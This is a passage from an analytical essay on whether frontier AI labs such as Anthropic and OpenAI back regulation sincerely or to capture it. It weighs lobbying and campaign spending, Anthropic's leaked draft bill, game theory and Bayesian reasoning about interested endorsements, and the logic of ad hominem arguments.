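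*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company was on the defensive after the leak. Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei took a different position, writing in passages that thezvi quotes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. A lab that wanted weak rules would probably ask for the opposite, because protection from lawsuits is among the most valuable things a federal law could give it.

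Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the essay reflects what Anthropic wants. In October he had called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. After the essay came out in November, he pointed out that Anthropic had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", which contained none of the essay's sensible proposals. Common Dreams (2026) quotes his conclusion that Anthropic wants to race ahead "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible". His two judgments are compatible, because he first compared the draft with other labs' conduct and then with Amodei's own proposals. But he overstates his case when he says that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying fits his conclusion, since the company endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year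 freeze.

Anthropic's compliance with SB 53, a law it endorsed, is a further sign of softening. Thezvi writes that the company prepared one safety framework to satisfy the law and kept a separate internal policy, and takes this as a sign that it will give the state one document and use another "for real". Keeping a stricter internal policy would be harmless in itself, but if the legal document is the weaker of the two, it limits what California can enforce.

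### Where the money went

OpenAI and Anthropic have both spent record sums on federal lobbying. The first-half figures in the table come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays the Financial Times and reports that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in how the companies report their costs.

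These sums can't distinguish between the four explanations, because a company can spend as much supporting a bill as opposing it. Exame points out that even a filing that lists a bill doesn't show which provisions the company supported. Much of the lobbying also had little to do with dangerous models. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying topics included children's online safety and the cost of electricity for data centers, and OpenAI's included copyright.

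Campaign spending reveals more, because candidates take public positions. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). A company that secretly wanted weak rules would be taking a considerable risk by helping to elect people who have written strong ones.

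This money also contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors. That total helps show how much influence the industry is trying to buy, but it combines donors who funded opposing sides in the same races.

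Anthropic's political allies sometimes want different laws from its lobbyists. In November a Public First memo listed among its goals for 2027 a federal AI law that lets states make their own rules, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Weeks earlier, Anthropic had circulated a draft that would override some state rules. The company may have been seeking a compromise that a Republican Congress would pass, while hoping for something stronger later. It may also have funded strong regulation in public while asking for weaker regulation in private.

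Some of Anthropic's donations fit none of the four explanations particularly well. Days before the election, the company gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and a voter-turnout group, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which repeats reporting from the New York Post. The party said the money would help elect Democrats and defeat a ballot measure that Trump supported. Companies often give to the party in power because they want access to legislators, whatever they plan to ask for.

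### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's public proposals also differ from the lobbying of its parent company, Google. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews and might later make them compulsory. A month earlier, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that Google was among the companies lobbying Congress to override state AI rules. About a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin, at the industry's expense, to meet executives and lobbyists from these companies. Google had also opposed SB 1047. Its record fits a preference for mild national rules, though Hassabis may not share that preference.

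Meta has seldom asked for strict rules, yet it spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That is more than Anthropic spent in the first nine months of the year. Large lobbying budgets are normal for technology companies, including those that nobody accuses of wanting licensing rules.

### Precautions that cost the labs money

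Sincere leaders should sometimes give up advantages that a merely calculating company would keep. Anthropic's best example is its decision to postpone the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety incident forced the delay. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its defenses against misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Amodei argued that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab leads by three months, a six-week delay gives up nearly half its lead.

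Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back. The company might have needed the time anyway, for instance because it lacked chips or the model's design wasn't ready. METR's staff inside the company might be able to find out. The rest of Anthropic's research also continued during the delay. According to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had recently found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

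Anthropic also wants the law to require a longer wait than it imposes on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on improving future ones. Amodei suggested that Congress require 60 to 90 days. A sincere lab has a good reason to want this difference, because it would fall behind if it waited three months alone but not if every lab did. But a lab that wanted credit for caution without slowing down much might also choose two weeks.

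Anthropic's decision to drop a safety pledge in February 2026 is harder to reconcile with sincere concern. Its safety policy had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei defends building AI at all by arguing that a careful lab can improve the industry's behavior while it is at the frontier, but not after it falls behind. Someone could sincerely believe this, but the pledge mattered most when competition made a pause difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it for that situation. In November Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but he gave no test for deciding this.

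OpenAI has also made sacrifices, including pausing the training of its most advanced models in September 2026. The pause followed security failures that had already drawn public attention, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than a precaution taken before anything went wrong would have been.

### Investors and customers

The timing of the labs' warnings is the strongest support for the publicity explanation. In September 2026, as both labs prepared to sell shares to the public, their chief executives warned that their own models were dangerous. In an article that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, the Associated Press asked what they had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the warnings were meant to win over investors before the listings and the midterm elections. He said that by presenting themselves as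 the safest bet, the largest labs could draw money and computing power away from smaller competitors, "creating a wall or a moat within this sector". Investors would be creating that barrier to entry without the government's help, so it wouldn't be regulatory capture.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but the Associated Press didn't attribute the rise to the essay, and Common Dreams says he posted it that night, which would be after trading had closed. The essay also came too late to help the offering, though Anthropic and its staff still benefit when the share price rises.

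Warnings could just as easily frighten investors. Reuters observed in October that federal requirements might hurt the industry's profits by slowing the release of new models. A company that wanted only attention would not need to pay for obscure work on the definition of a covered developer.

In Anthropic's case the publicity and sincerity explanations are especially hard to tell apart, because Amodei openly relies on the commercial value of a good reputation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. If his strategy works, safe practices will attract staff and customers, so evidence that Anthropic profits from its reputation does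 not show whether he believes in the strategy or only wants the profits.

Some critics in the Associated Press article suspected the labs of using their warnings to avoid outside control. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed out that the labs wanted to choose their own evaluators and weren't asking for more oversight from the center, which already tests some of their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thought the talk served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. In his November essay, Amodei asks for compulsory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, which partly answers Stosz's objection.

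### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The fear of AI predates the labs' products, which counts against the claim that the labs invented it to obtain favorable laws. Amodei worked on AI's risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that some great companies would come first.

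Amodei's early work is good evidence that he didn't take up his concern about AI safety to protect Claude from competitors. Altman's statements are weaker evidence, since he was about to seek money and staff for a lab whose stated purpose was to make AI safe. Even an honest belief from 2015 can become useful later, and the person who holds it may then lobby mainly for other reasons.

Hinton and Kokotajlo have warned of extinction after leaving a lab, and Bengio has done so as an academic researcher. Their sincerity, like Hinton's reply to Ng, doesn't show whether a particular company is honest when it repeats the warning.

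In late 2024, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely tested the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy by compiling what technology executives had said about extinction. Most had played down the risk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level abilities. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", Mark Zuckerberg described such fears as closer to hysterical than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only current head of a technology giant who had said explicitly that AI might end humanity, although Google's Sundar Pichai had mentioned losing control of it. Lovely argued that if such fears served the industry's interests, more of its leaders would spread them.

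This is a good argument against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker one against LeCun's accusation, which concerned the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Companies in different markets have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to large labs and start-ups alike and would lose customers if licenses put the start-ups out of business, whereas a frontier lab might gain. Lovely's survey also predates the summer of 2026, when Nadella and others praised Hassabis's plan to regulate frontier models.

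Lovely's observations about Altman are a better test of the motive claim. As OpenAI came closer to profitability, Altman began to play down the risk of extinction, saying in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." An essay he wrote in September 2024 didn't mention it. If he had been exaggerating to win licenses, he stopped before he got them. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or decided that investors preferred optimism. Either way, he didn't run a steady campaign of fear to exclude competitors.

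Lovely also quotes an anonymous employee at one of the labs who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant" and usually found the concern genuine. Private conversations are a good way to judge sincerity, but this is one person's impression of colleagues.

### What can the record establish about intent?

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because the company asked for weaker provisions and several of its amendments reached the text. An accuser would still need to show that legislators accepted them because of OpenAI and that this harmed the public. Even then, it would be corrosive capture. The public record contains no comparable example of OpenAI or Anthropic persuading a legislature to burden small developers.

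That absence makes the motive claim, as LeCun and Sacks stated it, less likely than they suggested. It doesn't refute the claim, because lobbyists seldom publish what they say in meetings, and Anthropic's October draft became known only through a leak. OpenAI's conduct from 2022 to 2025 is easiest to explain as a search for lighter rules. Anthropic's endorsements and donations point to real support for regulation, but its draft bill and abandoned pledge suggest that this support weakens when a rule would let someone else stop the company.

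Bullock reports that people at Anthropic describe the October draft as a mistake. He finds this implausible, but a company may not have a single motive, because its executives, lobbyists and lawyers often want different things from the same bill. As a test, he proposes that someone draft the strong federal law that Amodei's essay describes, and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Endorsing the bill would be weak evidence of sincerity if it had no chance of passing. It would be better evidence if Anthropic kept supporting the bill once Congress was close to passing it, and opposed amendments that would make it easier for Anthropic to comply.

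## Does a lab's motive bear on whether the rule it backs is sound?

If a sound rule is one that leaves the public better off than having no rule, its soundness depends on its effects, not on why a company supports it. Even if a leaked memo proved that Anthropic supported mandatory testing only to hurt its competitors, the rule's wording, costs and effects on safety would be the same. This argument for ignoring motive is largely right, but legislators can't observe a rule's effects in advance. They rely partly on what the labs tell them, so the labs' motives matter when legislators judge that information.

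### Why a bad motive doesn't make a bad rule

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from instead of the reasons for it. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. Nor would it be right merely because she had held it bravely and lost campaign donations. People who admire a lab can make the same mistake as people who distrust it. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model may have taken courage, but that wouldn't make a bill its executives proposed a good one.

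The accusation against the labs also resembles a circumstantial ad hominem, which dismisses a position as based on self-interest rather than evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with industrialists whose studies find that their factories pollute within the legal limits. The studies may be accurate even though they serve the industrialists' interests.

Klement accepts that a belief's origin can count against it, but only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable, but about half its answers are right. If a friend got an opinion from one, we'd have no reason to think the opinion false. Klement thinks anti-reliable sources are rare. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of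 whatever their parents believe.

If a lab supports whatever is profitable, and profit has no connection with the public interest, then the lab's support for a rule is not evidence either way about whether the rule is sound.

### When motive is a fair reply

Some people argue for regulation by pointing to the labs' own behavior. They reason that a company would be unlikely to warn that its product might cause a catastrophe unless the danger were real. Senator Durbin was amazed in 2023 that large companies were pleading for regulation, which suggests how persuasive this argument can be.

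Klement defends arguments that infer a belief is true because its truth best explains why someone holds it. But he points out that a critic can answer them by offering a better explanation, even one that looks like a genetic fallacy. If a wish for entry barriers or publicity would explain a lab's warning equally well, the warning alone is no longer evidence of the danger. The capture accusation is fair when critics use it this way, but it doesn't affect other arguments for the danger, such as those based on test results.

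The philosopher David Hitchcock thinks that people who allege bias are usually doing something reasonable. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, he discusses a slide from a 2005 talk on climate change. It said that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all criticisms of climate predictions. Hitchcock suggested to the speaker that he had meant this as a warning to examine the criticisms very carefully, and the speaker replied, "Exactly!" But according to Scientific American, Douglas Walton, a philosopher who specialized in such arguments, considered attacks on a person's character usually fallacious, though legitimate when character is relevant to the point at issue.

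Hitchcock's generous reading fits much of what the labs' critics write, but they sometimes rely on suspicion more than they should. The Hot Air article on Amodei's November essay tells readers to begin by asking where people's interests lie. It then claims that the proposed regulation would "necessarily" rely on institutions that Anthropic, its investors and their associates control. That would be a serious defect if it were true. But in the article's own summary of the proposal, government agencies either test the models or license the organizations that do. An agency could license evaluators with no connection to Anthropic, so the proposal does not make that control necessary.

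### Arguments and testimony

A listener can check an argument's premises and logic regardless of who offers it. With testimony, the listener's reason to believe the claim is that the speaker says so. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that someone who doubts a speaker's credibility is responding to a statement, not an argument. That doubt is sensible if the speaker's word is the only support for the claim.

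Amodei's case for legislation includes both an argument and testimony. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that voluntary agreements aren't enough, because a single company that backs out can put the public at risk. Anyone can assess that argument without trusting him. But outsiders have to trust his testimony that no security incident caused Anthropic to delay its next model, unless someone with enough access can check it.

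Economists who study communication make a similar distinction. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two groups of theories. In one, speakers can withhold information but not lie, because listeners can verify whatever a speaker reveals. In the other, known as "cheap talk", listeners can verify nothing and speakers can lie without penalty.

A speaker's self-interest does little damage when listeners can verify what they hear. Suppose many labs have run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and none can forge a result. If a regulator assumes that silent labs scored 50 on average, every lab above 50 will publish its score. The silent labs now average 25, and once the regulator realizes this, every lab above 25 has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst labs stay silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this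 reasoning in 1981. The reasoning holds only if the regulator knows that the labs have results and treats silence as a bad sign.

A law can therefore make the public less dependent on the labs' honesty. The version of SB 53 that Anthropic endorsed would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments in confidence and follow rules to protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Provisions like these let officials examine some of what a lab knows, though an internal assessment still reflects the lab's choice of what to test.

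### What interested advice loses

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) model an adviser who privately observes a number, such as the size of a danger, and sends a message about it to a decision-maker who cannot check it. The decision then affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that when the two want different things, the adviser in effect reports only a range in which the number lies.

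Suppose a danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and a regulator wants a rule whose strictness matches the danger. The lab always wants the rule 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules hurt its competitors. If the regulator believed the lab's reports, the lab would report 60 when the danger was 50. A regulator who expected this would subtract 10, the lab would respond by adding 20, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the lab's reports.

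The lab can still be honest if its message is cruder. Suppose it can say only "low", for a danger below 30, or "high", for anything above. The regulator then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65. At a danger of exactly 30, the lab would like a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Below 30 it does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. But the regulator can't distinguish a danger of 35 from one of 95.

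How much the regulator learns depends on how far apart its preferences and the lab's are. If the lab wanted only 5 extra points of strictness, it could credibly report one of three ranges instead of two. If it wanted 25 extra points or more, its messages would carry no information. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, full disclosure is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, and the receiver gains nothing from talk when their interests are directly opposed. The labs and the public are between these extremes, because a lab may profit from an unnecessary rule but a catastrophe would hurt its owners and staff too.

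The direction of a lab's bias also affects which of its statements deserve more weight. When the lab wants extra strictness, "low" means the danger is somewhere in the bottom 30 points, and "high" means it is somewhere in the top 70. If the lab instead wanted the rule 10 points weaker, "low" would cover everything up to 70 and "high" only the top 30. A warning is therefore more informative from a company that dislikes regulation, and a reassurance is more informative from one that likes it. Since OpenAI spent years seeking lighter rules, legislators may learn more from its September 2026 call for mandatory ones than from the same call by a lab that had always wanted them.

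In the strongest version of the accusation, a lab would want licensing however small the danger was. It would say whatever led to licensing, so a regulator couldn't learn from its warnings whether AI was dangerous or safe. Real labs face more restraints than the sender in the model, because employees resign and talk, competitors contradict them, and a company caught lying loses credibility for its next request.

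### How much should an endorsement count?

Probability theory can show how far a lab's support for a rule should change anyone's mind. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. As with the lobbying record, this means comparing how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is above 1, the evidence supports the claim, and if it is below 1, the evidence counts against it.

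Suppose 50 of 100 proposed rules are sound. A lab with a stake in the rules endorses sound ones with probability 0.8 and unsound ones with probability 0.6, because it likes some unsound rules that hurt its competitors. It will endorse 40 sound rules and 30 unsound ones, so its endorsement raises the probability that a rule is sound from 0.5 to 40/70, or about 0.57. The table compares this lab with other sources.

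| Who endorses the rule | Chance of endorsing a sound rule | Chance of endorsing an unsound rule | Probability that the endorsed rule is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| An interested lab | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| A lab that ignores soundness | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| A lab that prefers unsound rules | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

Self-interest makes the lab's endorsement much weaker evidence than the expert's, but the endorsement still counts slightly in the rule's favor. It counts against the rule only in the last case, where the lab is more likely to support an unsound rule than a sound one. That case is a numerical example of Klement's anti-reliable source.

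A sincere lab's endorsement can also be uninformative. LeCun believed that some executives were genuinely worried but wrong. If so, they might endorse nine out of ten strict rules whether or not the rules were sound, and their support would leave the probability that a rule is sound at 0.5. An endorsement is informative when the endorser can tell good rules from bad ones, which takes knowledge as well as honesty.

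Support from several labs is weaker evidence than it seems, because labs with the same business model tend to profit from the same rules. If three interested labs judged a rule independently and all endorsed it, the probability that it was sound would rise to about 0.70. When their interests overlap, the second and third endorsements may add little to the first.

Direct evidence soon matters more than any endorsement. Suppose outside engineers try out the tests that a rule would require, and get a result ten times as likely if the rule is sound as if it isn't. Someone who had put the probability that the rule is sound at 0.57 because of the interested lab's endorsement should raise it to about 0.93. Someone who had put it at 0.40 because they thought the lab preferred unsound rules should raise it to about 0.87. The two would then nearly agree about the rule, despite their different opinions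 of the lab.

A person's opinion of the danger can also shape their opinion of the source. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examines how judgments of a speaker and of a message affect each other. Someone who finds the idea of human extinction absurd will reasonably trust a lab less after hearing it predict extinction. But if they then cite that distrust as a separate reason to reject the prediction, they are counting their original doubt twice. LeCun's case against the labs is open to this objection because his suspicion of their warnings rested heavily on his low estimate of the danger.

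### Have the accusers shown that labs favor bad rules?

To count a lab's endorsement against a rule, the accusers have to show that the lab often backs unsound rules and that it backs sound ones less often. Most of their evidence concerns only the unsound rules.

Erick Erickson's column in Townhall makes a typical argument from motive. He notes that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, that OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026, and that Meta had made more than $60 billion in a year. He argues that a regulatory moat is the cheapest advantage available to companies without an annual profit. This gives the labs a reason to support an unsound rule that excludes competitors, but not a reason to reject sound rules, some of which would also burden competitors. If a lab were equally likely to back sound and unsound rules, its support would give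 legislators no evidence for or against a rule.

Erickson comes closer to providing the necessary evidence when he notes that Amodei's September essay asked for audits but didn't mention product liability, which could cost Anthropic much more than audits. If liability is the better rule, a lab that wants audits and avoids liability is making a bad choice for the public. But leaving liability out of one essay doesn't show that Amodei opposes it, and in November he asked Congress to leave companies' existing liability in place.

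Other accusers argue from the history of older industries. Malone (2026), in *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, recalls that Chicago's largest meatpackers supported federal inspection before Congress strengthened it in 1906. They wanted the Treasury to keep paying for the inspectors, and it did. Malone, drawing on the economist Patrick Newman, says the law also imposed federal requirements on the packers' smaller competitors.

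The case shows that an industry can welcome regulation for profit, but it is weak evidence that such regulation is unsound. By Malone's own account, the packers had supported inspection since 1891 because European governments were restricting American meat over sanitary concerns. Inspection was profitable because it reassured customers about a real problem. Government funding also spared small packers the inspectors' fees, though not the cost of meeting the standards. Deciding whether the public gained would require evidence about disease, prices and how many small packers closed.

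A better test would list the bills that each lab had supported, opposed or ignored, and ask judges who didn't know the lab's position whether each bill was sound. Nobody has done this, and the accusers can't substitute their own verdicts. Someone who considers every demanding AI law unsound will think Anthropic has a terrible record, since it endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws, and will think OpenAI was right to oppose SB 1047 in 2024. But this person has already decided that the laws are bad, so Anthropic's record adds nothing to the case against them.

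People who want stronger laws judge some of the same conduct the opposite way. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reads Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 as the work of a company more afraid of rules against itself than worried about rules for everyone. If he is right, Anthropic rejects some sound rules because they are strict. That would help meet the missing condition, but it would be a reason to distrust the labs' objections to regulation as well as their support for it.

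### A rule that serves the labs and the public

A rule that benefits a company doesn't necessarily harm the public, though many accusations rest on that inference. A simple example comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. Two labs must each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly before releasing it. The numbers below are each lab's profit, with Lab A's first.

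| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A skips testing | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both labs test, each earns 3. If only one skips testing, it releases its model earlier, wins the other's customers and earns 4, while the other earns nothing. If both skip, neither gains an advantage and accidents frighten customers away from both, so each earns 1.

Lab A does better by skipping tests whether Lab B tests (4 rather than 3) or skips (1 rather than 0). Lab B is in the same position, so both skip and earn 1 each, although both would prefer to test and earn 3 each. A promise to test doesn't solve the problem, since each lab gains by breaking it. Amodei describes this difficulty in his complaint about voluntary commitments, and Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is an example of it.

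A binding rule that fines a lab 2 for skipping tests can solve this. A lab that skipped alone would earn 2, less than the 3 it could earn by testing. If the other lab also skipped, it would lose 1, whereas it would break even by testing. Both labs therefore test, and each earns 3 instead of 1. If each untested model would have caused 5 units of harm to other people, the rule also prevents 10 units of harm. Purely selfish labs would lobby for this rule, and the public would be right to accept it.

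The labs' payoffs in the table would be the same even if the tests were worthless. Each lab might earn 3 because testing prevents accidents, or because waiting for the tests lets both labs spend less on racing each other, as *The American Conservative* suspects. Legislators can't tell from the labs' gain which explanation is right, so they would have to find out what the tests prevent.

In the game, a greedy lab should most want a rule that binds only its competitor, as in a joke reprinted by Hot Air that has Amodei writing an essay called "We Must Regulate My Competition". Such a rule would give the favored lab 4, compared with 3 under a rule for both. Exemptions that happen to fit the sponsor are therefore more suspicious than a uniform duty. A lab that already tested while its competitor skipped would also gain from a uniform rule, rising from 0 to 3. Karpf noticed this advantage in Anthropic's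 proposals, but any lab more responsible than its competitors would have it.

The game makes two important simplifications. It assumes that customers don't reward testing enough for a lab to do it without a rule, and it includes only two players, both American labs. The companies it leaves out may determine whether the rule benefits anyone. A start-up that couldn't afford the tests would lose under the rule, and a Chinese lab outside the law could take customers from both of the American ones. InfoCom reports that Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for milder rules.

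### The options a lab leaves out

A lab's motive can influence policy even if everything the lab says about its proposal is true. Suppose the lab offers a bill that would benefit the public by 2 units and doesn't mention a stronger one worth 5. The lab is right that its bill is better than nothing, but legislators who compare it only with doing nothing will pass it and lose the other 3 units. Knowing the lab's interests gives them a reason to look for the missing alternative, though not to reject the bill.

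Anthropic's draft bill has several omissions of this kind. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the draft would not let the government block a model over harms such as fraud carried out with AI. The draft also set a high threshold for damage or deaths. Baker Botts noted in November that, judging by the labs' recent reports, no incident had reached it.

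Thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock, who observed that the competing FRONTIER Act gave regulators strong powers to write detailed rules, while Anthropic's draft gave them almost none. But Bullock also found improvements in Anthropic's version, including better access to information for auditors. A lab that only wanted to escape scrutiny would have had little reason to add those.

The draft federal bill would also have overridden some state laws. If those laws were worth more to the public than the bill, passing it would make people worse off. Thezvi thought it wasn't obvious that the draft would make people safer even compared with no regulation at any level.

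Anthropic offered a less selfish explanation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a safety law that didn't limit other regulation. Thezvi replied that even a discussion draft becomes the starting point for later negotiations. Both accounts could be true, since a company can misjudge what Congress would accept in a way that benefits the company.

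A lab has less control over which options are considered when other people can see its draft and propose alternatives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would change the bill after critics said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Congress was also hearing much stronger proposals. Mother Jones mentions heavy taxes on AI companies and a pause in frontier development, and Common Dreams describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

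### Who enforces the rule

Motive matters more once a law depends on somebody's judgment. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* explains that we guard against conflicts of interest mainly because they corrupt decisions. Judges withdraw from cases where they have a personal stake because everyone else must live with the verdict, whereas someone with a stake who offers an argument leaves the decision to the listener.

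Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would review each developer and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the labs could pay these evaluators. The draft bans payments tied to the result, but an evaluator who wants another contract may still hesitate to report a client. The evaluators would face this pressure whether Anthropic proposed the arrangement from greed or for convenience, though the lab's motive affects how hard it would exploit it.

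Some rules depend less than others on a lab's goodwill. A duty to publish a document by a certain date works much the same whether or not the company likes it, because anyone can see whether it has complied. A duty to keep risks "acceptable" depends on who defines the word and who supplies the evidence. Regulators will also rely more on the labs' cooperation if they can't update a law as models change. A legislator who suspects a lab's motive has good reason to prefer rules that can be enforced without that cooperation.

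### Accusers with stakes of their own

LeCun worked for Meta when he first made the accusation, Ng invests in AI companies, and Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks hold stakes in many more. If a commercial interest makes a lab's support for a rule weaker evidence, it must do the same to an investor's opposition. Suppose an investor opposes unsound rules with probability 0.8 and sound ones with probability 0.6, because some sound rules would cost him money. His opposition should lower the probability that a rule is sound from 0.5 to about 0.43, by as much as the interested lab's endorsement raises it.

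Now suppose the lab endorses a rule and the investor opposes it, each judging independently. Out of 50 sound rules, the lab would endorse 40, and the investor would oppose 24 of those 40. Out of 50 unsound rules, the lab would endorse 30, and the investor would oppose 24 of those 30. Half of these 48 disputed rules are sound, so the rule is as likely to be sound as it was before either of them spoke.

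Pointing out an accuser's interests, however, doesn't answer the accusation. Hitchcock still defends this kind of reply, known as tu quoque ("you too"), with an example from the logician Richard Whately, in which a sportsman accused of cruelty for killing hares and trout asks why his accusers eat meat. The accusers then have to explain how the two kinds of killing differ, even though the question doesn't prove that hunting is harmless. Similarly, Sacks's AI investments don't clear Anthropic, but he has to explain why a financial interest discredits Amodei's opinion of a bill and not his own.

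Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, study the more drastic claim that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain position at all. Applied evenly, that standard would disqualify nearly everyone in this dispute, most obviously lab executives and investors, but also safety researchers whose grants depend on concern about AI and academics with funding from a technology company. Congress could then no longer consult most of the people who understand the subject.

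Distinguishing argument from testimony is fairer to the accusers. Andreessen's account of what Biden's officials told him in private is testimony, so his support for Trump and his investments are good reasons to want confirmation. But anyone with the text of Anthropic's sample legislation can check Sacks's claim that it used a threshold of 10^25 operations, regardless of his investments in AI companies. Investors also have private knowledge that legislators need. When they say that a rule would destroy start-ups, they could disclose what compliance would cost the companies they fund, just as a lab that warns of a dangerous model could let outsiders test it.

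## How can these proposals be judged without settling anyone's motive?

Legislators will seldom learn why a company wants a rule, but they can examine the rule itself. Six questions cover most of what worries people about regulatory capture, and none of them requires a verdict on anyone's sincerity:

- Is there evidence of the danger that doesn't come from the labs?
- Would the rule reduce the danger?
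- Who would pay, and are small developers exempt?
- Who would choose the regulators and the outside evaluators?
- Would another rule do as much with less harm to new entrants?
- What have the sponsors left out, such as liability for harm?

A bad answer to one question doesn't necessarily rule out a proposal. Congress can easily add a missing exemption, for example, but no amendment will help if the danger isn't real. The questions also apply to a proposal to leave AI alone, since somebody bears the risk of doing that too.

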